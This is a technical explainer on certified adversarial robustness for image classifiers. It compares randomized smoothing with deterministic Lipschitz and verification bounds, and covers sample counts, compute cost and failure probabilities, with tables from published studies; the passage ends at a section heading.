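# Sampled and deterministic robustness certificates: computing cost and failure probability

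## What a robustness certificate guarantees, and two ways to compute one

A robustness certificate guarantees that a classifier's prediction stays the same for every perturbation of an input smaller than a stated size. The classifier is usually a neural network that sorts images into classes. The guarantee is needed because, for many trained networks, an attacker can compute a change to an image that is too slight for a person to see but makes the network return a different class. Two groups reported this weakness independently in 2013 and 2014, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one family of certified networks. Researchers call the change an adversarial perturbation and the altered image an adversarial example. Random noise of the same size almost never changes the predicted class, so testing on noisy images does not reveal the problem.

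The two main ways to compute a certificate are randomized smoothing and deterministic bounds. Randomized smoothing runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and computes the certificate from how often the network gives each answer. A deterministic bound is computed from the network's weights and structure, without sampling. Smoothing applies to any network, but it takes many evaluations and leaves a small chance that the certificate is false. Deterministic bounds have no such built-in chance of error, but they restrict the network's design or need other heavy computation.

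### Measuring a perturbation

The size of a perturbation depends on the norm. Write δ for the list of changes, one entry per pixel value. The ℓ1 norm of δ is the sum of the absolute changes, the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares (ordinary straight-line distance), and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, give a sense of scale for ℓ2. On an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 255, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of ℓ2 norm 1.0 could change one pixel by 255, or 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8. The other two norms rank these changes very differently:

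| Change to the image | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 value by 255 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 values by 25 | 9.8 | 0.98 | 0.098 |
| 1,000 values by 8 | 31.4 | 0.99 | 0.031 |

A radius therefore means little without its norm. A common test on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, lets every value change by up to 8/255, which is a small perturbation in the ℓ∞ norm. But each image has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, which an ℓ2 certificate of radius 1 would not cover.

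The certified radius, R, is the perturbation size up to which the certificate holds for one input. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and that have a certificate at the stated radius. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at ℓ2 radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1.0 and 12% at radius 3.0, choosing the best noise level for each radius. The classifier used for the 49% result was right on 67% of unperturbed images.

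The correctness condition has to be part of the definition because a certificate alone shows only that a prediction is stable. Brau and colleagues note that if the model is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) give the extreme case of a classifier that assigns probability 0.75 to the same class for every input, which receives a certificate everywhere but is useless. They also point out that an image an attacker has already altered can receive a certificate, because the certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction, regardless of which prediction is correct. A small rotation of an image can be a very large perturbation in any ℓp norm, so the usual certificates are unlikely to cover it.

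### Why surviving attacks is not enough

Testing a classifier's robustness by attacking it and counting the failures takes less computation than computing a certificate. An attack searches a region for an adversarial example, usually by following the gradient of the network's error, and checks only a small fraction of the points there. If it finds none, one may still exist among the points it did not check.

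This kind of evidence has a poor track record. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) said that a strong defence must hold against future attacks as well as existing ones, and that its designers should at least try an adaptive attack, which is built with full knowledge of the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose designers had attempted adaptive attacks.

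Standard attacks can still overstate a defence's robustness. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied a CIFAR-10 defence that gives each true class a spare "dummy" partner. Training steers adversarial images into the partner class, and at prediction time the system translates the partner back into the true class. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, is designed only to push an image out of its true class, so it kept pushing images into the partner class, where they did no harm. The defence classified 58.61% of images correctly under AutoAttack, but only 29.52% when Yu and colleagues used an attack that pushed images away from both classes at once.

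Stronger attacks can't be counted on to find every adversarial example, as *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) shows. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points near certain inputs while resisting attack everywhere else. They then ran a strong attack, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, as well as AutoAttack, and discarded every planted point that either one found. That left 206 known adversarial examples that both attacks had missed. In the two networks where they measured the distance, the planted points lay on average less than 0.001 from the boundary of the correct region, inside perturbation balls of radius 0.2 and 0.5. These are toy networks with 10 to 75 input values, built to be deceptive, so the result doesn't show how common such points are in ordinary networks.

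### False certificates and missed certificates

A certification procedure can make two kinds of error. It issues a false certificate when it declares an input robust even though a perturbation within the stated radius changes the predicted class. It misses a certificate when it fails to establish that an input is robust at that radius, although it is. In formal verification terms, set out in the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a sound method never issues a false certificate and a complete method never misses one.

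A false certificate is a much more serious error than a missed one. A missed certificate understates how robust the classifier is, and the user can still act cautiously, but a false one defeats the purpose of certifying. The scoring at the annual competition for neural network verifiers reflects this difference. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 10 points for a correct verdict, 0 for "unknown" or a timeout, and minus 150 for an incorrect verdict. Most practical methods accept missed certificates in exchange for speed. They either prove robustness or return no verdict, and they may return no verdict even when the input is robust.

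A smoothing certificate can be false because the random samples were unrepresentative. The procedure limits the probability of this to a chosen level α, called the failure probability. A software bug can also cause a false certificate in any method, including those whose mathematics allows no error.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found a case of the second kind. They took an ordinary network for handwritten digits, with no special robustness, and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. A bug in an existing deterministic certifier made it greatly underestimate the network's sensitivity, and it certified 98.42% of 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust at ℓ2 radius 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found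 adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

That case required someone to tamper with the weights, but the examples planted by Zhou and colleagues exposed a bug that produced false certificates without any tampering. On one network, two leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, each certified all nine inputs that had a hidden adversarial example nearby. Both relied on a library that treated the windows in a pooling layer as if they never overlapped or left gaps, and gave no warning when they did. The developers have since fixed the bug, and α,β-CROWN later won the 2026 competition. "Deterministic" therefore means that no failure probability enters the calculation, but a bug in the code can still make the certificate wrong.

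### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Smoothing starts from any classifier f, called the base classifier, and builds a new one from it. The smoothed classifier g returns, for an input x, the class that f most often returns when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ lands independently on every coordinate of x:

g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Let p_A be the probability of the most frequent class under this noise and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same class for every perturbation whose ℓ2 norm is below

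R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, which turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64. If the remaining tenth of the answers is split among several classes, so that p_B is only 0.05, the radius rises to about 0.73. With p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, it is about 1.16.

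The theorem assumes nothing about f, so smoothing works on networks of any design. Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, but the formula stays valid with a lower bound in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B. Sampling can supply both bounds. Most people estimate only p_A and set p_B = 1 − p_A, which reduces the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The formula is easiest to justify with two classes, A and B. Suppose all we know is that f returns A on 90% of the noisy copies of x. An attacker shifts the input by δ, and the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. How far the share of A can fall depends on where in the input space f returns A. We don't know this, so we assume the worst f, the one for which the share falls most. It returns A where copies of x are common and copies of x + δ are comparatively rare. For two Gaussian clouds of the same width, the ratio of the second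 density to the first grows steadily in the direction of δ and is constant at right angles to it. The worst f is therefore a linear classifier that returns A everywhere on x's side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, placed so that this side holds 90% of the original cloud.

The flat boundary lies at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x, and after a shift of δ the share of A is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). This share stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which means the centre of the cloud has not reached the boundary. For any other base classifier with the same p_A, the share of A after the shift is at least as large.

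The same argument shows that the radius cannot be improved without further information. For any perturbation longer than R, there is a linear base classifier with exactly these class probabilities whose smoothed prediction changes. Real networks are not linear, and their smoothed versions are often robust beyond R. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier at inputs they had certified and found adversarial examples within 1.5R for 17% of the inputs and within 2R for 53%. For the reasons above, the failed attacks do not prove that the remaining inputs are robust at those distances, but they suggest that the formula leaves a fair amount of true robustness uncertified.

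### Bounding the network directly

The deterministic alternative is to bound how fast the network's outputs can change. A classifier computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. The gap between the top two scores is what the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) calls the margin. The Lipschitz constant L is the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the list of scores has constant L in the ℓ2 norm, a perturbation δ moves it by at most L‖δ‖. The margin shrinks by at most √2·L‖δ‖, because the top score can fall while the runner-up rises. The prediction therefore cannot change within a distance R = margin/(√2·L) of the input. Brau and colleagues illustrate this with a CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 on the image, but a perturbation of size about 0.07 was enough to eliminate it.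 A network designed to have L = 1 certified a radius of about 0.24, for which the formula requires a margin of only 0.34. A large margin is therefore evidence of robustness only if L is known to be small. Other deterministic methods do not use L, and instead propagate the whole set of allowed perturbations through the network layer by layer, keeping an outer bound on the possible scores.

### The two certificates describe different functions

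Smoothing can be described in the same terms. Applying Φ⁻¹ to each smoothed class probability gives a score that changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance, whatever the base classifier. The gap between the top two scores therefore changes by at most 2/σ per unit of distance, and dividing the gap by 2/σ gives the Gaussian radius again. Smoothing, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) puts it, "replaces the deterministic classifier with a noise-averaged one". The bound and the certificate apply only to the smoothed classifier g, and the base classifier f can be as fragile as before.

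Replacing f with g can change the predictions a great deal. If f is linear, f and g are identical. Otherwise the class regions change shape. In toy-data experiments in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021), bounded regions shrink as σ grows, while large open ones expand. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect on a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise. Before smoothing, the network's accuracy was between 78% and 96% in every class. After smoothing at σ = 0.5, at least eight of the ten classes scored 0% and one scored 98%, so the smoothed classifier was presumably returning that one class for nearly every image, and those predictions could still have had large certified radii.

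For this reason, people who use smoothing train the base classifier on noisy images. The theorem does not require this, but the certificates are rarely useful without it. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists this dependence on noisy training among the method's main limitations. Training with noise helps but does not remove the distortion. When Mohapatra and colleagues trained and smoothed at the same noise level, accuracy on the worst CIFAR-10 class fell from about 68% at σ = 0.12 to 21% at σ = 1.00, while accuracy on the best class fell from 93% to 73%.

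A deterministic bound usually applies to the network itself, which returns an answer after a single evaluation. The exception is smoothing over a finite set of noise values, where one can count every vote and so obtain a deterministic bound on the smoothed classifier. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, treats ordinary networks and smoothed networks as separate kinds of system to certify. If a team certifies by smoothing but deploys the base classifier to avoid the noisy evaluations, it has no certificate for the system its users are running.

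Suppose smoothing gives a radius of 0.64 for an image and a Lipschitz bound gives 0.24. These are estimates of two different distances, because each method certifies a different classifier, and each classifier has its own nearest adversarial example. The 0.64 applies to the majority vote of a network trained on noise, and the 0.24 applies to a single evaluation of a network with constrained weights. The two classifiers may even assign the image different labels.

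## How many samples a smoothing certificate needs

The radius formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) has one unknown, the top-class probability p_A. For a neural network, the only practical way to estimate p_A is to run the network on n noisy copies of the input and count how often it predicts each class. These runs take up nearly all of the computation for a smoothing certificate, and n also limits how large a radius the certificate can have.

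### Why sampling is necessary

For a few classifiers, p_A is easy to compute. For example, with a two-class linear classifier, p_A is Φ(d/σ) for an input on A's side of the boundary at distance d from it.

In general, p_A is the integral of the Gaussian density over the region of input space where the base classifier returns A. For a deep network, nobody has a usable description of that region, so one has to run the network at a point to find out whether the point belongs to it. Numerical integration on a grid is infeasible. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a grid with two noise values per coordinate has 2³⁰⁷² points, a number with 925 digits.

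Random sampling avoids this problem because its error doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. Each noisy copy gets the answer A with probability p_A, so the number of A answers among n independent copies follows a binomial distribution. The observed share of A answers therefore has standard deviation √(p_A(1 − p_A)/n). A larger image makes each evaluation slower but doesn't increase the number of evaluations needed for a given precision.

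### The Certify procedure

Cohen and colleagues turned this into a procedure called Certify, and most later work uses it with few changes. For one input x it runs as follows:

1. Evaluate the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of x and note the most frequent class. Call it A.
2. Draw 100,000 fresh noisy copies, evaluate the base classifier on each, and count how many times it returns A. Call the count k.
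3. From k and n = 100,000, compute a lower bound on p_A that is correct with probability at least 1 − α, where α = 0.001.
4. If the lower bound is above one half, return the class A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain.

Suppose σ = 0.25 and most of the first 100 answers are "dog", as are 99,000 of the 100,000 fresh answers. The lower bound on p_A is then 0.989, Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.29, and the certified radius is about 0.57. If only 50,200 of the fresh answers were "dog", the lower bound would be just under one half and the procedure would abstain. With these settings, a certificate requires about 50,490 "dog" answers.

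Cohen and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − α, Certify either abstains or returns a class and radius that are correct for the smoothed classifier. This probability is over the random draws for a single input. The next section covers what it implies for a whole test set.

The threshold of one half follows from setting p_B = 1 − p_A, which assumes that every answer other than A goes to the same runner-up. Certify therefore abstains, for example, when the network returns A on 45% of noisy copies and no other class on more than 5%, even though the full formula gives a radius of about 0.76σ. Cohen and colleagues accepted losing such certificates because they found that the remaining answers typically went to one runner-up. The standard way to bound every class separately is to divide α among all the classes, which loosens each bound. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized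 Smoothing* (2025) introduced a division that loosens the bounds less, typically only as much as if there were three to five classes.

### The Clopper–Pearson bound

Step 3 requires a lower bound that is valid for every possible value of p_A. The usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound (1934), which comes from the exact binomial distribution.

Suppose k of the n copies returned A. The probability of getting k or more A answers rises with p_A, and the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is the value of p_A at which this probability reaches α. If p_A were any smaller, the chance of k or more A answers would be less than one in a thousand, so the procedure rules those values out. The bound exceeds the true p_A only when such an unlikely count has occurred, and the probability of that is at most α.

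In software the bound is a single function call. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which applies smoothing to perceptual hashes (short fingerprints that similar images share), gives it as

lower bound = the α-quantile of the Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution,

or zero if k = 0. The time this takes is negligible next to the time for the network evaluations.

A simpler bound would use the normal approximation and subtract a few standard deviations from the observed share k/n. That approximation fails when k/n is close to 1, the case that matters most for smoothing. If all n copies return A, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the formula gives a lower bound of 1 and an infinite certified radius.

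The exact bound, by contrast, is slightly too cautious, as Voráček (2024) explains in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*. A count out of n can take only n + 1 values, so there are only n + 1 possible lower bounds. The true chance of error can therefore equal α for at most n + 1 values of p_A, and it is smaller for all others. For p_A very close to 1, the chance of error is zero. However, no bound that depends only on the count is tighter.

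### Why the class and the bound need separate samples

Certify uses separate samples to choose a class and to bound its probability because the Clopper–Pearson bound is valid only for a class chosen before seeing the count. Taking the most frequent class among the 100,000 answers and bounding its probability from the same answers would save a little time, but choosing a class because it has the highest count biases that count upwards. If a network with ten classes answers completely at random, each class gets 10 out of 100 answers on average, but the most frequent class typically gets about 15.

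The effect on the failure probability is clearest when the network returns A and B with probability one half each. The true certified radius is then zero, so any certificate is false. If the procedure has already chosen A, it issues a false certificate only when A's count is unusually high, which has probability at most α. If it picks whichever class has the higher count, an unusually high count for either class produces a false certificate, so the probability can reach 2α.

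With separate samples, a wrong choice in step 1 rarely leads to a false certificate. Any class other than the top class has a probability of at most one half, so its lower bound exceeds one half with probability at most α. Otherwise, Certify abstains. The procedure therefore doesn't have to reserve any of its failure probability for step 1. Step 1 can also be short, because on most inputs the network returns its top class far more often than any other. The extra 100 samples add 0.1% to the computation.

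A later version of Certify, presented in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (Seferis, Kollias and Cheng, 2024), uses the same n answers to pick the class and to bound its probability. For an image with p_A = 0.95 this makes no practical difference, since the same class would lead in any sample of reasonable size. Near a tie, the stated α is not quite accurate. *Double Down on Defense* uses independent samples for the two steps, although there are only two classes to choose between.

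### The largest radius that n samples can certify

Even a perfect result leaves some doubt about p_A. Suppose all n copies return A. If the true probability is p, the chance of this is pⁿ. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the p for which this chance equals α, so

lower bound = α^(1/n), and R ≤ σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

No input can get a larger radius from n samples, however robust the smoothed classifier is there. Cohen and colleagues point to the extreme case of a base classifier that returns A everywhere. The true radius is infinite, but the certificate stops at the same ceiling as for any other classifier. For α = 0.001 the ceilings are:

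| Samples, all returning A | Lower bound on p_A | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

With α = 0.001, if all n samples give the same answer, the lower bound on that answer's probability is roughly 1 − 6.9/n, where 6.9 is the natural logarithm of 1,000. Ten times as many samples therefore shrink the gap between the bound and 1 by a factor of ten. But the certified radius grows slowly, because Φ⁻¹ changes little when the gap shrinks in the thin tail of the normal distribution. A tenfold smaller gap adds only about 1σ to the radius at the top of the table and about 0.5σ at the bottom.

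Cohen and colleagues say that certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 10⁵ samples, which is the right order of magnitude. More precisely, it takes about 218,000, and 100,000 samples can certify a radius of at most 3.81σ.

The ceiling appears in published results. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at radius 0.5 and none at radius 1.0, because the ceiling was 0.25 × 3.81 ≈ 0.95. With σ = 0.5, they certified 29% at radius 1.5 and none at 2.0, where the ceiling was 1.91. Curves of certified accuracy against radius therefore decline gradually and then drop straight to zero at the ceiling. The sample count causes this drop, so the smoothed classifier may still be robust at that distance.

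One way to raise the ceiling is to increase σ, since the ceiling is a multiple of it. At σ = 0.25, a radius of 1.0 is 4σ, and certifying it takes 218,000 unanimous samples. At σ = 0.5, the same radius is only 2σ, and about 300 unanimous samples are enough. But more noise makes the smoothed classifier less accurate. On ImageNet, its accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.0. For large radii, more noise is still usually the only realistic option, because certifying a radius of 2.0 at σ = 0.25, which is 8σ, would take about 10¹⁶ samples for a single image.

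### What fewer samples cost on ordinary images

On most images the answers are not unanimous, and the ceiling isn't what limits the radius. Take an image for which 99% of the noisy copies return A. If p_A were known to be exactly 0.99, the radius would be 2.33σ. The certified radius depends on how many samples support the 99%:

| A answers | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 99 of 100 | 0.911 | 1.35σ |
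| 990 of 1,000 | 0.976 | 1.98σ |
| 9,900 of 10,000 | 0.9865 | 2.21σ |
| 99,000 of 100,000 | 0.9890 | 2.29σ |

Reducing the number of samples from 100,000 to 1,000 cuts computation by 99% and the radius by about 14%. The radius shrinks by a similar proportion for an image with a 90% share, from about 1.26σ to 1.11σ. The estimate at 100,000 samples is already so precise that even infinitely many samples would add less than 2% to the radius in both cases.

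Seferis and colleagues found the same pattern across whole datasets. They took the classifiers that Cohen and colleagues had released, ran certification on about 500 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with α = 0.001, and averaged the certified radii:

| Dataset and noise level | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.12 | 0.121 | 0.192 | 0.238 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0.203 | 0.319 | 0.385 |
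| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.50 | 0.276 | 0.430 | 0.501 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.00 | 0.284 | 0.448 | 0.513 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.25 | 0.208 | 0.333 | 0.477 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.50 | 0.326 | 0.602 | 0.734 |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.00 | 0.425 | 0.663 | 0.875 |

On CIFAR-10, using 1,000 samples instead of 10,000 reduced the average radius by 13% to 19%, a loss Seferis and colleagues round to 20%. Using 100 samples reduced it by 45% to 49%. The losses on ImageNet were larger, at 18% to 30% for 1,000 samples and 51% to 56% for 100.

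I would put more weight on the CIFAR-10 rows.

The Clopper–Pearson bound alone can't account for the 30% drop in average certified radius at σ = 0.25 on ImageNet when the sample count fell from 10,000 to 1,000. The largest certifiable radius falls by only 23%, and an image whose top class gets 99% or 90% of the noisy samples loses only about 10% of its radius. Images close to a tie lose a larger proportion, but their radii are too small to affect the average much.

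Seferis and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb for the loss. They replaced the Clopper–Pearson bound with its normal approximation, p_A − z√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n), where z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to α (3.09 for α = 0.001). They then put this into the radius formula with an algebraic approximation to Φ⁻¹. For p_A above about 0.8, the fraction of the ideal radius that survives turns out to be almost the same for every image:

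certified radius / ideal radius ≈ 1 − 1.64·z/√n.

This gives 98% at 100,000 samples, 95% at 10,000, 84% at 1,000 and 49% at 100. For the image with a 99% share, the exact figures are 98%, 95%, 85% and 58%, so the rule works well down to about 1,000 samples but is too low at 100. The noise level σ cancels out of the ratio. The rule assumes that p_A isn't so close to 1 that the ceiling limits the result.

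Sampling affects certified accuracy at a fixed radius differently from the average radius. An image loses its certificate at radius R only if its p_A lies just above the required value Φ(R/σ), in a band at most z/(2√n) wide. If the images' p_A values are spread evenly between one half and 1, the share of images in that band is at most z/√n, which is about 10 percentage points at 1,000 samples and 1 point at 100,000. Seferis and colleagues measured losses smaller than this bound. The bound does not apply at a radius above the ceiling, where every image loses its certificate.

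They suggest running as few as 100 samples per input and using these formulas to extrapolate to the radius that a larger sample would give. This is a reasonable way to estimate how robust a classifier is overall, but an extrapolated radius is not a certificate, because the α guarantee covers only the radius computed from the samples actually drawn.

### A smaller α is cheap and a larger radius is expensive

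The formula for the ceiling also shows how n depends on α. To certify radius R when every sample agrees, one needs

n = ln(1/α) / (−ln Φ(R/σ)) ≈ ln(1/α) / (1 − Φ(R/σ)).

The failure probability enters only through its logarithm. Cutting α from one in a thousand to one in a million doubles ln(1/α) and so doubles n. The radius enters through the tail probability 1 − Φ(R/σ), which shrinks faster than exponentially as R grows:

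| Radius | Samples at α = 0.001 | Samples at α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 40 | 80 |
| 2σ | 300 | 600 |
| 3σ | 5,100 | 10,200 |
| 4σ | 218,000 | 436,000 |
| 5σ | 24 million | 48 million |

Raising the certified radius from 3σ to 4σ multiplies the sample count by 43, and raising it from 4σ to 5σ multiplies the count by 110. Cutting the failure probability by a factor of a thousand doubles the count.

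If n stays at 100,000, the same cut in α lowers the ceiling only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. For the image with 99,000 agreeing answers, the radius falls from 2.29σ to 2.27σ. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy on ImageNet barely changed when they varied α.

Voráček notes that when samples disagree, the gap between the observed share and the bound shrinks roughly as √(p_A(1 − p_A)·ln(1/α)/n) if many samples differ from the majority, and as ln(1/α)/n if very few do. In both cases, n must still grow in proportion to ln(1/α) to keep the gap the same size.

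The user must choose n before sampling begins. If 100,000 samples are too few, the user cannot simply draw more and compute the bound again, because the first attempt used up the whole failure probability. Adaptive methods, which a later section describes, account for repeated computations of the bound from the start.

### From samples to hours

A certificate takes close to n times as much computation as one network evaluation. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that certifying one CIFAR-10 image with a 110-layer network took 15 seconds on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, or roughly 0.15 milliseconds per noisy copy. Certifying one ImageNet image with a 50-layer network took 110 seconds, or roughly 1.1 milliseconds per copy.

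At those speeds, certifying the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 at one noise level takes about 42 GPU-hours. Comparing four levels, as Cohen and colleagues did, takes about a week on one card. The 50,000 validation images of ImageNet would take about 64 GPU-days at one noise level, but Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 of them, which takes about 15 hours. Such subsets are still common. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* used 500 ImageNet images and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with n = 10,000.

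Certification is still slow on more recent hardware. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, standard smoothing with 100,000 samples took 9.8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 123.5 seconds per ImageNet image on NVIDIA A100 data-centre GPUs. The CIFAR-10 network had the same 110-layer design as in 2019. The ImageNet network was a vision transformer, a different type from the one Cohen and colleagues timed, so the difference between the two ImageNet times doesn't reflect hardware alone. At 123.5 seconds per image, certifying the full ImageNet validation set would take about 71 GPU-days.

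Small devices are much slower because they can process few noisy copies in parallel. In the same experiments, certifying a CIFAR-10 image with the 110-layer network took 91.8 seconds on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras. On a Raspberry Pi 4, certification took 690.9 seconds, more than eleven minutes, even with SqueezeNet, a network designed to be small.

Sampling also takes most of the computing time when the model predicts a number instead of a class. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) reports 5 to 10 seconds per certificate on an A100 with 10,000 samples. Its certificates also use estimates of the output's variance and gradient. An optimisation step then finds the radius, usually in less than a second.

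Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *RRISE* that standard smoothing has to repeat this sampling for every input. The 100,000 evaluations for one image can't be reused to certify the next. This matters more for a deployed system that has to certify each new input as it arrives than for a researcher who certifies a test set once. A camera that produces ten images a second would need about a hundred A100s to certify every frame at the CIFAR-10 rate of 9.8 seconds per image.

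### Prediction needs fewer samples

A system that needs only the smoothed classifier's answer, without a radius, can use far fewer samples. Cohen and colleagues' procedure for this, Predict, runs the base classifier on n noisy copies and compares the counts of the two most frequent classes. If those two classes were equally likely, the votes between them would split like tosses of a fair coin. Predict returns the leading class if fair tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one with probability at most α, and abstains otherwise. It returns a class other than the smoothed classifier's true answer with probability at most α.

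With 100 samples, all going to two classes, and α = 0.001, the leading class needs at least 67 votes. Fewer can be enough if the votes are spread over many classes. For example, 40 votes for the leading class and 10 for the runner-up are enough, because 50 flips of a fair coin would give a split that uneven only about once in 40,000 tries. Certify would abstain on the same image because 40% is below one half.

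On ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, Cohen and colleagues measured how often Predict abstained and how often it returned the correct label:

| Samples | Abstained | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 69% |

A prediction with 100 samples took 0.15 seconds, while a certificate took 110 seconds. Raising n from 100 to 10,000 let Predict return a class for another 11% of the images, but only 4 percentage points of that were correct answers, and the smoothed classifier was wrong on the other 7. At every sample count, Predict returned a class other than the most common one among 100,000 samples on 0% of the images, after rounding.

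Only images close to a tie remain unsettled. With two classes, a 60–40 split needs about 270 samples for a 50% chance of an answer, and a 51–49 split needs about 27,000.

A certificate of radius R guarantees that the top class stays in the lead within that radius, but the lead can shrink almost to nothing near the edge. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker can therefore use a perturbation slightly smaller than R to make Predict abstain most of the time, without violating the certificate. Take an image with p_A = 0.99, for which R is 2.33σ. After a perturbation of length 2σ, the worst-case share of the top class is still about 63%, and Predict needs roughly 165 samples for an even chance of answering. At 2.3σ, the worst-case share is about 51%, and Predict needs around 25,000 samples. If a system must keep answering under attack, its designers should rely on a somewhat smaller radius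 than the certified one, or provide enough computing power to draw many more samples when the vote is close.

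## What the failure probability covers across a test set

Certify fails with probability at most α on each input, but benchmark results cover hundreds or thousands of inputs, so some of the certificates counted can be false even when Certify works as intended. The bound α does not cover other sources of error, such as biased random numbers and rounding.

### What α promises for one input

Suppose someone runs Certify on the same image many times, with fresh noise each time. With α = 0.001, it issues a false certificate on at most one run in a thousand, on average. On every other run it either issues a true certificate or abstains. An abstention counts as a success because it contains no claim that could be false.

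The failure probability α is different from the probability that an issued certificate is false, which depends on the inputs. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 inputs are exact ties, where the base classifier returns each of two classes half the time, and the other 100 are very robust. Any certificate for a tied input is false. Certify abstains on nearly all the ties, but by chance it issues about 10 false certificates, and 100 true ones for the robust inputs. About 9% of the certificates are then false, even though the failure probability was at most α = 0.001 on every input. A normal test set has few ties, but an attacker who chooses the inputs could submit only ties.

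The false certificates in this example would have very small radii. With 100,000 samples, a typical false certificate for a tied input has a radius of about 0.001σ. The chance of a false radius of 0.01σ or more is about one in 100 million.

### How many false certificates to expect

The expected number of false certificates is at most α times the number of inputs. For α = 0.001, this bound is 10 for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, 50 for the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, and 0.5 for the 500 ImageNet images that Cohen and colleagues certified.

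The actual number of false certificates is usually lower, partly because the Clopper–Pearson bound is slightly conservative. Even when the bound exceeds p_A, the certificate is often still true. For an image with p_A = 0.99, the radius would be 2.33σ if p_A were known exactly. In the rare runs where the bound is too high, it exceeds p_A by about 0.0001 on average, which adds about 0.003σ to the radius. The certificate is false only if there is an adversarial example within this larger radius. Cohen and colleagues' attacks on certified ImageNet images suggest that the formula often understates the true robustness by much more than 0.003σ.

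At a fixed radius, false certificates come almost entirely from images just below the threshold. With σ = 0.5, an image needs p_A above 0.841 for a radius of 0.5. An image at that threshold is certified by chance with probability 0.001. At p_A = 0.840, one standard deviation of the sampling error lower, the probability is about 0.00002, and at 0.839 it is less than one in five million. If the p_A values of 10,000 images were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, about 23 images would lie within one standard deviation below the threshold. The expected number of false certificates would be about 0.006, far below the limit of 10.

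### A guarantee for every input at once

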